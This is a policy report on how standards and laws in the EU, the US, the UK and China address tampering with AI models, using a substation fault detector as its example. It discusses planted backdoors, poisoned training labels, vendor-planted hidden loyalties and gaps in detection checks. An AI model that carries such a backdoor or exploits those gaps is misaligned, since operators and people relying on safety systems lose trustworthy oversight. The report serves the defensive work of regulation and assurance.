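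The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and one clause is headed "Acceptance criteria". However, that clause is less than a page long and has to cover every type of AI system, from medical imaging to recruitment, so it is unlikely to contain a figure such as "detect 95% of planted backdoors". Each provider will probably have to set and defend its own figures.

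### When a provider can do something else

The draft's third principle may be its most contentious provision. It lets a provider use an alternative to a technique that is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies this in its technical documentation.

A good argument for this flexibility is that many detection methods work on only some kinds of model. A fixed list of techniques would force some providers to run useless tests, and it would soon be out of date. But the provider both chooses the alternative and writes the justification, so it could decide that repeating the training run was unattainable because it had thrown away the random seed. Whether that excuse is accepted will depend on who reads the documentation and how much they know.

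The draft standard prEN 18282 has two other gaps. It leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so it doesn't fully cover an intruder who breaks into a download server and swaps the weights file. A vendor who followed prEN 18282 alone might search carefully for poisoned data and never check the file's hash. NIST's taxonomy of attacks has the same gap. The draft also addresses interference by "unauthorized third parties", which leaves out a vendor that plants a hidden loyalty in its own model.

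It defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", a definition taken from an ISO standard. This works well for a customer database but less well for a model, because a model file with a backdoor can be complete and pass every ordinary accuracy test.

### What happens to the draft next

National bodies had until July 14, 2026 to comment on the draft, according to CEN. No result appears to be public as of December. CEN-CENELEC forecasts publication on January 12, 2027, and lists the draft as not harmonised.

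The wording may change little before then. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary shortcut for AI standards. If national bodies approve a draft at the comment stage, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and save the comments for the next edition. If they do this for prEN 18282, a sound objection to the third principle could have no effect for years.

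Publication alone won't give prEN 18282, the standard for model security, legal force, because the Commission has to review and cite it first. The only close precedent is EN 18286, which covers vendors' quality management procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). At the same pace, prEN 18282 would gain legal force in about mid-April 2027.

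The whole programme is late, with the original deadline of April 2025 for these standards moved to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. By July 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and had 35 in progress, including one on logging, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards office. There have also been complaints about openness. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, the European Ombudsman called for outsiders to get a clearer view of the work.

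Until the standard is ready, providers can use guides such as the *Cybersecurity guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The guideline suggests measures for resisting alterations and protecting data.

### The UK code and ETSI's baseline

A different body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), has published a finished European standard on AI security, based on a British code. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and has 13 principles. The government wrote it partly as a basis for an ETSI standard. ETSI kept the 13 principles in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), also known as EN 304 223. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that national standards bodies approved it. The standard covers deep neural networks, including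 generative AI, in systems meant for real use, so it would cover a typical fault detector.

The UK code is more specific about integrity than most documents of its kind. In paraphrase, its main provisions on tampering are:

- Developers shall release cryptographic hashes for model components they make available to others, so that recipients can verify them.
- Developers shall document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how they used it. They should record at least the source and the date.
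- Developers and operators shall repeat evaluations on released models they intend to use.
- Developers should keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other model settings.
- Operators shall log system and user actions. They should analyse the logs for anomalies, including those that data poisoning could cause.
- Developers and operators should monitor the model's internal states where they feel this would help.

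The provision on hashes gives the utility what it needs for an identity check, but it doesn't call for a signature to protect the hash. A vendor could go further by signing the model in the OpenSSF format. The code also has a general requirement to track and authenticate assets. A strict auditor could read this as a duty to check the hash, while a lenient one might accept an inventory in a spreadsheet.

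The code realistically acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and asks for records of where data came from to help them trace it. A developer could use those records to check whether its dataset included a web page now known to be malicious. They would help much less at the substation, where the attacker works for a private labelling firm and nobody has reported an attack.

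The code's wording is weakest on settings and monitoring. Its provision for unauthorised edits, like the one to Grok's system prompt, is that developers "should" keep a log, which helps investigators but doesn't prevent the edit. The provision on internal states leaves the decision to the organisation being audited, so an auditor could almost never find a breach.

Even the firmer provisions do not prescribe a method. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples of how to meet each one and states that other solutions are acceptable. As with prEN 18282, this flexibility means that two laboratories could test the same vendor against the code and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

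### ISO/IEC 42001 and 27090

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. Companies that follow it can hire an outside body to audit and certify them. CEN adopted it as a European standard, *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, in 2026.

An annex lists 38 controls. One requires a documented process for recording the provenance of data over its life. Others require the organisation to plan how it will monitor a working system and to keep event logs at least while the system is in use. None specifically requires anyone to verify a model's weights. Organisations can leave out a control if they explain why they don't need it.

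The European Commission asked for EN 18286 because, it says, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. A vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives the utility some reassurance that someone is responsible for the model and keeps records. It doesn't show whether a particular weights file is free of tampering, so a purchasing department can't rely on it as a security test.

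ISO/IEC 27090 addresses the problem more directly. It covers security threats to AI systems, including poisoning, and ways to detect and reduce them. But its title, *Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems* (BSI, 2025), describes it as guidance. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft for comment in April 2025, and the European draft standard prEN 18282 still cited it as a draft in May 2026. Its largest practical effect so far may be on vocabulary, because prEN 18282 adapts its definition of data poisoning.

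### NIST's practices for developers

In the United States, NIST's SP 800-218A, finalised in July 2024, has the clearest wording on model weights. It adds AI-specific advice to NIST's general guide to secure software development. It recommends that developers protect weights and configuration parameters from unauthorised access and change, and that they supply hashes or digital signatures for their models. It also advises anyone building on an existing model to verify its integrity and provenance first.

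It also asks developers to analyse training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before they use it, and to track where the data came from when they know. An origin check like this is most likely to work before the data is used.

NIST wrote SP 800-218A for generative AI and other very capable general-purpose models. A substation fault detector is outside its intended scope, although a vendor could still use its practices. The document covers development but not the operation of a finished system, so it doesn't recommend a runtime monitor at the substation. Its practices are only advice, and it doesn't specify how much poisoned data an analysis must be able to find.

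### Control overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

NIST's work on systems in use builds on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies must apply controls from it, and many companies use it by choice. An overlay is a selection of those controls with instructions for a particular kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS, since renamed COSIS), with five use cases. One of them, for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, suits the substation well.

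Several existing controls can protect weights and settings without any new security theory:

| Control | What it asks for | At the substation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SI-7, integrity | Tools that detect unauthorised changes to chosen software and information | Hash the weights and the alarm threshold |
| CM-3, change control | Review, approval and records for changes to settings | A second engineer approves any new threshold |
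| CM-14, signed components | No installation of chosen components without a recognised signature | Check the vendor's signature before an update |
| SR-4, provenance | Records of where components and data came from | Keep the labelling firm's name with each batch of recordings |
| SI-4, monitoring | Monitoring for attacks and unauthorised use | Watch for inconsistent sensor readings |

These controls are much closer to testable requirements than a general duty to keep AI secure is, but many contain blanks that each organisation fills in. For example, one part of SI-7 calls for integrity checks on items the organisation chooses, at times it chooses. The utility could write "the weights and alarm threshold, at start-up and every minute", but an auditor might also find that it had complied in full if it wrote "the weights file, once a year".

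A good overlay would fill in the blanks, or at least set minimum values. This is probably the most useful thing the COSIS project could do about tampering, because auditors already know the underlying controls. The overlays appear to be unfinished as of December 2026, so nobody can yet claim to comply with a final version.

The Cyber AI Profile is more general. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025, and it too appears to be unfinished. It describes what the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which organisations use to plan their security, mean for AI. Those outcomes include assessing the authenticity and integrity of software before acquiring and using it, protecting data in storage and in use, and monitoring running systems for signs of trouble. They cover all three of the utility's questions, from the approved file to the attack in progress. But an outcome such as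 "software is monitored" doesn't specify how strong the monitoring must be. The profile will help a utility's managers decide what to spend money on, but engineers will need the overlays or something like them to decide what to build.

### China's standards

China has gone furthest in setting numerical requirements, though mostly for a problem other than tampering. In 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, a technical document on generative AI services. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. GB/T marks a recommended standard, but regulators rely on these requirements when they review chatbots before public release.

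TC260-003 requires developers to have people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must pass. Developers must also put at least 1,000 questions to the finished model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. An outsider could check whether a model meets these thresholds. However, the checks look for illegal and harmful content, so they can miss a poisoned document whose content is legal.

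The threshold would be far too loose to catch poisoning in any case. A sample of 4,000 with a 96% pass mark can contain 160 bad items and still pass. If an attacker had planted false labels in 1% of the substation's recordings, the sample would contain about 40 false labels, and the dataset would pass even if the inspectors recognised every one.

Other provisions address tampering more directly. Under TC260-003, providers should separate the computers used for training from those that run the model, continuously monitor for malicious inputs, and regularly audit their development software. The document also bars one person from both labelling and reviewing data in the same task. That rule would make the labelling attack harder, since the attacker would need an accomplice or a careless reviewer. A companion standard on data labelling, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect at the same time as GB/T 45654.

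All of these apply to generative AI. GB/T 42888-2023 is a closer match for a fault detector, since it sets out security requirements for machine-learning algorithms in general and ways to assess them. It is also a recommended standard.

### How the documents compare

The utility could assemble a reasonable set of checks by taking hashes from ETSI, data analysis from SP 800-218A and integrity monitoring from SP 800-53. It would still have to decide for itself how often to check, how many planted attacks a test should catch and how many false alarms to accept.

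| Document | Status in December 2026 | Identity check | Origin check | Runtime monitor | Mandatory wording | Pass mark for tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prEN 18282 | Draft, due January 2027 | Partly, as conventional security is out of scope | Yes, for poisoned data and components | Yes, through detection measures | Yes, but providers can justify alternatives | Has acceptance criteria, probably without fixed figures |
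| EN 304 223 and the UK code | Published | Yes, developers release hashes | Partly, through data records and repeated evaluations | Logging required, analysis recommended | Mixed | No |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Still a draft in May 2026 | No requirement | Advice on poisoning | Advice on detection | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published | No specific check | Data provenance records | Monitoring plan and event logs | Yes, but organisations can exclude controls | No |
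| SP 800-218A | Final | Yes, hashes or signatures | Yes, analysis of training data | No, covers development only | No | No |
| NIST overlays (COSIS) | Apparently unfinished | Yes, through SI-7 and CM-14 | Partly, through SR-4 | Yes, through SI-4 | For federal agencies that select the controls | No, many values left to the user |
| Cyber AI Profile | Apparently unfinished | As a goal | As a goal | As a goal | No | No |
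| TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 | In use | No specific check | Samples data for harmful content | Yes, for malicious inputs | Yes, within recommended documents | No, figures cover content only |

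## Which general laws could make these checks compulsory?

As of December 2026, no general law in the European Union, the United States, the UK or China appears to require a fault detector to pass a test for tampering before a utility can use it. The EU's AI Act comes closest. From December 2027 it will require high-risk systems to resist tampering, but most vendors will assess their own compliance. US federal law on the subject applies mainly to the government and its suppliers.

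### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Lawmakers rarely write technical tests into a statute. They can give a standard legal force in several other ways:

- A law can make a harmonised standard the easiest way to comply, though a vendor may use another method.
- A law can refer to a standard or let an agency choose one. US federal agencies have to apply controls from NIST's SP 800-53 for this reason.
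- A government can write the standard into its purchase contracts, which binds only companies that want to sell to it.
- A regulator can refuse to license a product until it passes.
- After an accident, a court can treat a departure from the standard as evidence that the product was defective or its maker careless.

Only licensing guarantees that someone checks the model before it is in use. The utility can require the same tests in its contract with the vendor, without waiting for a government to act.

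### Is the substation model high-risk?

The AI Act's main security requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of electricity. A model that warns of failing electrical transformers probably qualifies, since the Act's recitals give water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, makes the answer less certain. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The regulation's recitals let the provider, the company that supplies the system, determine that purpose. Tools used only for efficiency or performance don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

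A vendor might therefore sell the model as a maintenance-planning tool. The utility could reply that a missed transformer failure can start a fire, but independent protective relays weaken that argument because they make a missed warning less dangerous.

### Article 15(5), phrase by phrase

If the model is high-risk, the key provision is Article 15(5). The table takes its wording from the European Commission's *Article 15*.

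| Wording | What it covers at the substation | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "shall be resilient" | The model has to withstand attacks | How many attacks, and how anyone would measure this |
| "unauthorised third parties" | An intruder who swaps the weights file | Changes by the vendor, and perhaps by its staff |
| "alter their use, outputs or performance" | Sabotage, subversion, a raised alarm threshold and altered sensor readings | Very little |
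| "by exploiting system vulnerabilities" | Malware that gets in through a software flaw | Perhaps an intruder who logs in with a stolen password |
| "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | Stronger protection for a major substation than for an office chatbot | The provider makes the first judgement |
| "shall include, where appropriate" | Measures against data poisoning and other named attacks | The provider can argue that a measure is not appropriate |
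| "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" | Detection as well as prevention | Any minimum detection rate |

The article lists the same five kinds of attack as prEN 18282, the draft European security standard. A swapped weights file is not on the list, but the general duty in the first sentence covers it. Article 15(1) also requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, so the vendor must maintain security after the sale.

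Article 15(3) requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but no similar rule requires them to state how many planted backdoors their tests caught. The provider would have to tell the utility that the model finds 98% of faults, but would not have to say whether anyone had looked for the ripple.

The Act also separates accidents from attacks, covering errors and faults in Article 15(4) and attacks in Article 15(5). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers study both as causes of unwanted changes in a model's outputs. An engineer who finds one altered weight may not know whether a fault or an attack changed it, so the vendor needs a procedure that works for either.

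### When the vendor makes the secret change

Article 15(5) would not apply if the vendor deliberately trained the model to miss faults in a rival manufacturer's transformers. The vendor is not a third party to its own product, and it needs nobody's permission to change the model before selling it.

An employee who plants the same backdoor without permission is a harder case. EU data-protection law does not count people working under a company's direct authority as third parties. A court might read the AI Act the same way, or it might decide that a saboteur was acting outside that authority. The labelling firm is easier to classify because it is a separate company, and its permission to label recordings did not extend to falsifying them.

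Other articles partly fill the gap. Article 10 requires training data to be as free of errors as possible, which covers false labels whoever wrote them. Article 17 requires procedures for managing changes to the system. Article 25(4) requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The vendor could probably use this requirement to obtain the labelling firm's records. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking that article.

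A vendor concealing a hidden loyalty in its product would also have signed a false declaration that the product complied. But an authority could punish the false declaration only after discovering the backdoor, and no article requires a test designed to detect tampering by the vendor itself.

### Logs, monitoring and self-assessment

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That period is short, because a backdoor may stay inactive for years before its trigger appears. The article also does not require logs to be tamper-evident.

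Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. This data could expose broad sabotage, but probably not a single missed fault. The Commission was originally going to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the Council of the EU text replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of learning of it.

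Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before sale. For electricity systems, the vendor does this itself by checking its own documentation and quality procedures, then signing a declaration. The first outsider to examine the substation model's security will therefore probably be the utility. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's own procedure instead.

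### Two start dates and an exemption

These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The amending regulation postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, which the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as stand-alone. The substation model would be one of these.
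- August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products.

The draft standard prEN 18282 could have legal force well before the earlier date.

Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model line, not just the units already sold, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

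It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change of design. If it does, a vendor that finds false labels in its data would have a reason not to train a clean replacement, since the new version could lose the exemption. The Commission could prevent this by stating that security repairs don't end the exemption.

### The largest general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had separate duties since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers to test these models against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure.

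Article 55 is not limited to "unauthorised third parties", as Article 15(5) is, so it covers a malicious employee more naturally. But it sets no detection rate for backdoors. A fault detector is far too small to fall under Article 55, although a vendor might build a maintenance assistant on a model that does.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connects directly or indirectly to a device or network. It would apply to a fault detector installed at the substation, but not to most purely hosted services. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from December 11, 2027.

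One of these requires a product to protect its data, programs and configuration from changes "not authorised by the user" and to report any corruption, which is closer to an identity check than anything in the AI Act. The wording covers the model's weights and alarm threshold. It also covers a change that the vendor secretly pushes to the substation after sale, because the utility did not authorise it, but not a backdoor that was in the product from the start.

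A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The 2026 amendment repeats this rule in the AI Act itself. The rule saves vendors from proving the same thing twice, but the Cyber Resilience Act's list of requirements does not mention data poisoning. The instruction to consider it in the manufacturer's risk assessment appears only in a recital, and recitals guide interpretation without creating duties of their own. An authority would therefore have a weaker argument for demanding proof that a vendor had searched for false labels if the vendor had relied on the Cyber Resilience Act to show compliance.

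### Liability after an accident

EU countries have to apply a new product liability directive to products sold after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm.

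Someone injured in a transformer fire could claim compensation under the directive. The utility could not use it to recover the cost of the transformer, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes property used solely for professional purposes. The utility would have to rely on its contract.

Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though some countries may remove this defence. A vendor might cite the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable. This argument should not work for the ripple, because the vendor could have compared the labels with repair records.

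### The US defence act

The most specific US federal provisions on tampering are in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to put in place a security policy for military AI. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and malicious code hidden in model files, and include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring systems against "unauthorized manipulation". The Secretary also had to report to Congress on current practice and its gaps by August 31, 2026. Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public.

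Section 1512 binds only the Pentagon, but Section 1513 extends to contractors through procurement rules. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Secretary must develop a security framework that covers data poisoning, adversarial tampering and continuous monitoring, and then change the procurement rules so that contractors must follow it. Covered technology includes model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate a model, so a contract clause could require both identity and origin checks.

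Congress set no deadline for the framework or the clause, only for a progress update. It also told the Secretary to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. No clause implementing section 1513 appears to be in force yet.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the framework is supposed to become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' security. That scheme is in doubt because on July 13, 2026 the Pentagon suspended its second phase, which would have required many contractors to pass an outside assessment from November 10. Self-assessments under the first phase continue, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reported that officials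 were still reviewing industry comments in September.

Two other sections of the act are further from making tests compulsory. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. Section 1533 requires a framework for assessing the models the Pentagon develops or buys, with testing procedures and security requirements. The framework is due by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). A Senate bill from October 2026 would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but its guidance would be voluntary, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

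### Civilian agencies and state laws

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires civilian federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use and monitor it afterwards. It presumes that safety-critical functions of infrastructure are high-impact. These rules would probably apply if the substation belonged to the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest, but they don't bind private utilities.

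Federal agencies must apply the SP 800-53 controls in the baseline for their system's risk level. The integrity control, SI-7, is in the moderate and high baselines. The controls on signed components and provenance are in neither, so an agency could comply without checking a model's signature.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification by "internal or external parties". That wording covers the malicious employee whom Article 15(5) may miss. But developers choose their own safeguards, and they must report tampering with weights only if it leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar aims but requires reports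 within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

Neither state law covers a fault detector, and Congress could override both. A bipartisan House proposal would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

### What became of the AI Action Plan?

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for almost exactly the embedded oversight that the substation needs. CyberScoop quotes the plan as saying that AI in safety-critical uses should be "instrumented to detect performance shifts, and alert to potential malicious activities". The plan named data poisoning and adversarial examples as two such activities.

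The plan is a policy document, so its use of "should" created no duty for anyone outside government. Its recommended actions under this heading were updates to the Pentagon's AI frameworks and an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. Sections 1512 and 1513 of the defence act have the same goal for military systems, but no general rule for civilian operators appears to have followed.

These checks are unlikely to become compulsory through licensing. An executive order of June 2, 2026 rejected the idea that security requires a licensing regime for AI development, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The government could still require the checks through procurement, which it is willing to use to shape how models behave. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance to its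 buyers on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. Buyers could ask for signed weights in the same way.

### The UK and China

The UK has no general AI statute. Its code of practice on AI security calls for vendors to release hashes, but the code remains voluntary, so vendors have no legal obligation to do so unless they promised it in a contract. Electricity companies do have general cybersecurity duties, which could apply to AI models even though they don't mention them.

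China relies more on approval before release. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of public services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. This makes recommended documents such as TC260-003 close to compulsory for chatbots. The rules exempt AI that an organisation does not offer to the public, so they would not cover the substation model. China's Cybersecurity Law would still require the utility to protect its data from tampering and keep network logs for at least six months.

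### Who could test the model?

Enforcers differ in whether they can examine a model or only the paperwork about it.

| Rule | Enforcer | Can it test a model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, electricity systems | National market surveillance authority | Yes, with access to training data, and to source code if other evidence is not enough |
| AI Act, largest general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | Yes, itself or through outside experts |
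| Cyber Resilience Act | National market surveillance authority | Yes, it can buy products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them |
| Section 1513, once it is in contracts | The Pentagon | As far as the contract allows |
| M-25-21 | The agency using the AI | Yes, if its contract gives enough access |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | No specific testing power |
| UK code | Nobody | The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers |
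| China's generative AI rules | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, it can test answers and demand details of training data |

The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office powers over some AI systems as well as models. It can enter a company's premises, order access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, except those used in critical infrastructure. A national authority therefore still oversees the substation's system, even if the vendor builds a future version on its own large model.

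Legally, that authority could obtain the weights and recordings and do most of what a good laboratory would. But it is doubtful that it would have the staff, since delays in setting up national authorities were one of the official reasons for postponing the law. It would also need a reason to pick this model out of thousands, and a backdoor wouldn't provide one while dormant.

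## What do regulators of vehicles, aircraft, medical devices and power grids require?

Regulators in all four sectors already have rules against unauthorised software changes, and most are worded broadly enough to cover a model's weights. None clearly requires anyone to search a trained model for a backdoor. Aviation and medical regulators have come closest, in proposals and draft guidance.

Aircraft, most higher-risk medical devices and, in much of the world, cars need official approval before use, so someone outside the manufacturer reviews the evidence first. A substation's fault detector needs no such approval. Grid regulators instead set rules for the utility and check later whether it followed them.

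### Cars and the UN cybersecurity rules

A UN forum writes vehicle regulations that the EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries apply. Each country appoints an approval authority and accepts the other countries' approvals. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cybersecurity. The EU has required compliance with it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

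The authority first examines how the manufacturer manages security and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It then examines each vehicle type and tests a vehicle of that type to check that the documented protections are present. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored any threat on the regulation's list, did not test adequately or supplied too little information. Manufacturers and suppliers must share the information the authority needs, in confidence, even if it includes trade secrets.

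The list covers identity checks and live attacks fairly well. It includes software altered before an update, stolen signing keys, and attacks that reinstall an old version. It also includes changes to settings such as the threshold for firing an airbag, the car's equivalent of the substation's alarm threshold. For falsified sensor data, it suggests comparing several sources.

It deals with origin checks in much less detail. One entry covers hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack", which would include a vision model with a backdoor. But the only remedy listed is following best practice in development, and the list does not mention training data. An authority could still ask about data poisoning, because the manufacturer's risk assessment must be "exhaustive" and cover any relevant risk.

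*UN Regulation No. 156* (Glama's copy), the companion rule on software updates, defines software as "digital data and instruction", so it covers model weights as well as code. The manufacturer must protect the authenticity of updates and keep a register of the software behind each approved system, with version numbers and data for checking integrity. In vehicles that use the scheme's identification numbers, an inspector can read those numbers through the diagnostic port.

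However, an intruder could change a braking model's weights without changing its identification number, and the vehicle would then pass an inspection that checked only the number. The regulation also accepts checksums as integrity data, and some checksums don't detect deliberate changes.

### Does vehicle approval cover what a model has learned?

These regulations treat a model as ordinary software that changes only through updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the UN negotiations, the forum's 2024 advice in *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* is that an AI update should not significantly change a certified function without new certification. A more recent paper on the same site describes retraining as producing a new version, which needs fresh validation and a controlled update under Regulation 156.

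That rule is sound for an update nobody has tampered with, but it gives less protection against a poisoned one, because the validation tests probably won't contain the trigger.

In March 2025 the UK and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI. In their paper, hosted on GlobalAutoRegs, they said that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. The group's draft reference document of May 2026 lists data poisoning among the risks, and a related catalogue matches 23 risks to standards that might help address them. Neither document creates a requirement. The group's mandate runs for another year, and a formal document is due in June 2027.

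ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, from choosing the training data to monitoring the model in use. The standard is voluntary. A manufacturer that follows it has to argue, with evidence, that errors in the model's outputs don't create an unreasonable risk. It concentrates on errors and leaves deliberate attacks mostly to the vehicle cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, but its data checks could still expose false labels, whether someone added them by mistake or deliberately.

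### The new rules on automated driving

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the forum had adopted rules for fully automated driving. The binding version, Regulation 185, can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated July 30 gives the countries in the agreement six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the EU will probably add the UN regulation to them.

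GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explaining that the new rules depend less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe). This approach makes sense for driving skill, since no list of tests could cover every road, but it makes less sense for tampering, where some tests have a clear right answer, such as whether a car refuses to load an altered weights file.

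Several governments are already proposing changes, according to a list of papers on GlobalAutoRegs:

- The UK found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching method of assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement.
- Japan wants the group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which one model does the whole driving task. It warns that investigators may struggle to reproduce such a model's decisions or find the cause of a crash. They would have the same difficulty deciding whether someone had tampered with it.
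- The Netherlands proposes an AI management system that would cover data, model development and change control. It would avoid AI test procedures for individual products and new approvals for model updates.

The Dutch proposal would give authorities the frame of reference they lack and spare them from approving the same system every few weeks. But it would also remove the step where an outsider might examine a retrained model.

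Monitoring after sale can't fully replace that examination. The European Commission tested safety indicators on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. An indicator like this might reveal sabotage across a whole fleet, but not a dormant backdoor.

### What a car must do when a check fails

Regulation 156 requires that a car be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway. Regulation 155 requires measures to detect and prevent attacks and to support a later investigation, but it lets the manufacturer decide how the car should immediately respond if altered model weights are detected while someone is driving.

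Under the new automated driving rules, a system that can't continue and gets no response from the driver must bring the car to a safe, controlled state, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. A UK paper from September 2026 lists open questions about what should happen afterwards, including when the car should disable the feature and what it should record.

China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, after an emergency stop, a car that relies on a human as backup may turn automated driving back on only once someone has restarted the vehicle. Restarting clears altered weights from working memory but would reload a swapped weights file, so the car should check the file's signature before the feature becomes available again.

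China has its own vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, which includes test methods as well as requirements. For example, testers can alter an update package and check that the vehicle rejects it. This is closer to a pass-or-fail test for tampering than anything in Regulation 155.

The regulator responds more slowly. Manufacturers report attacks and the state of their defences to the approval authority at least once a year. The authority can order repairs and, if the repairs are inadequate, withdraw the security certificate or the vehicle's approval.

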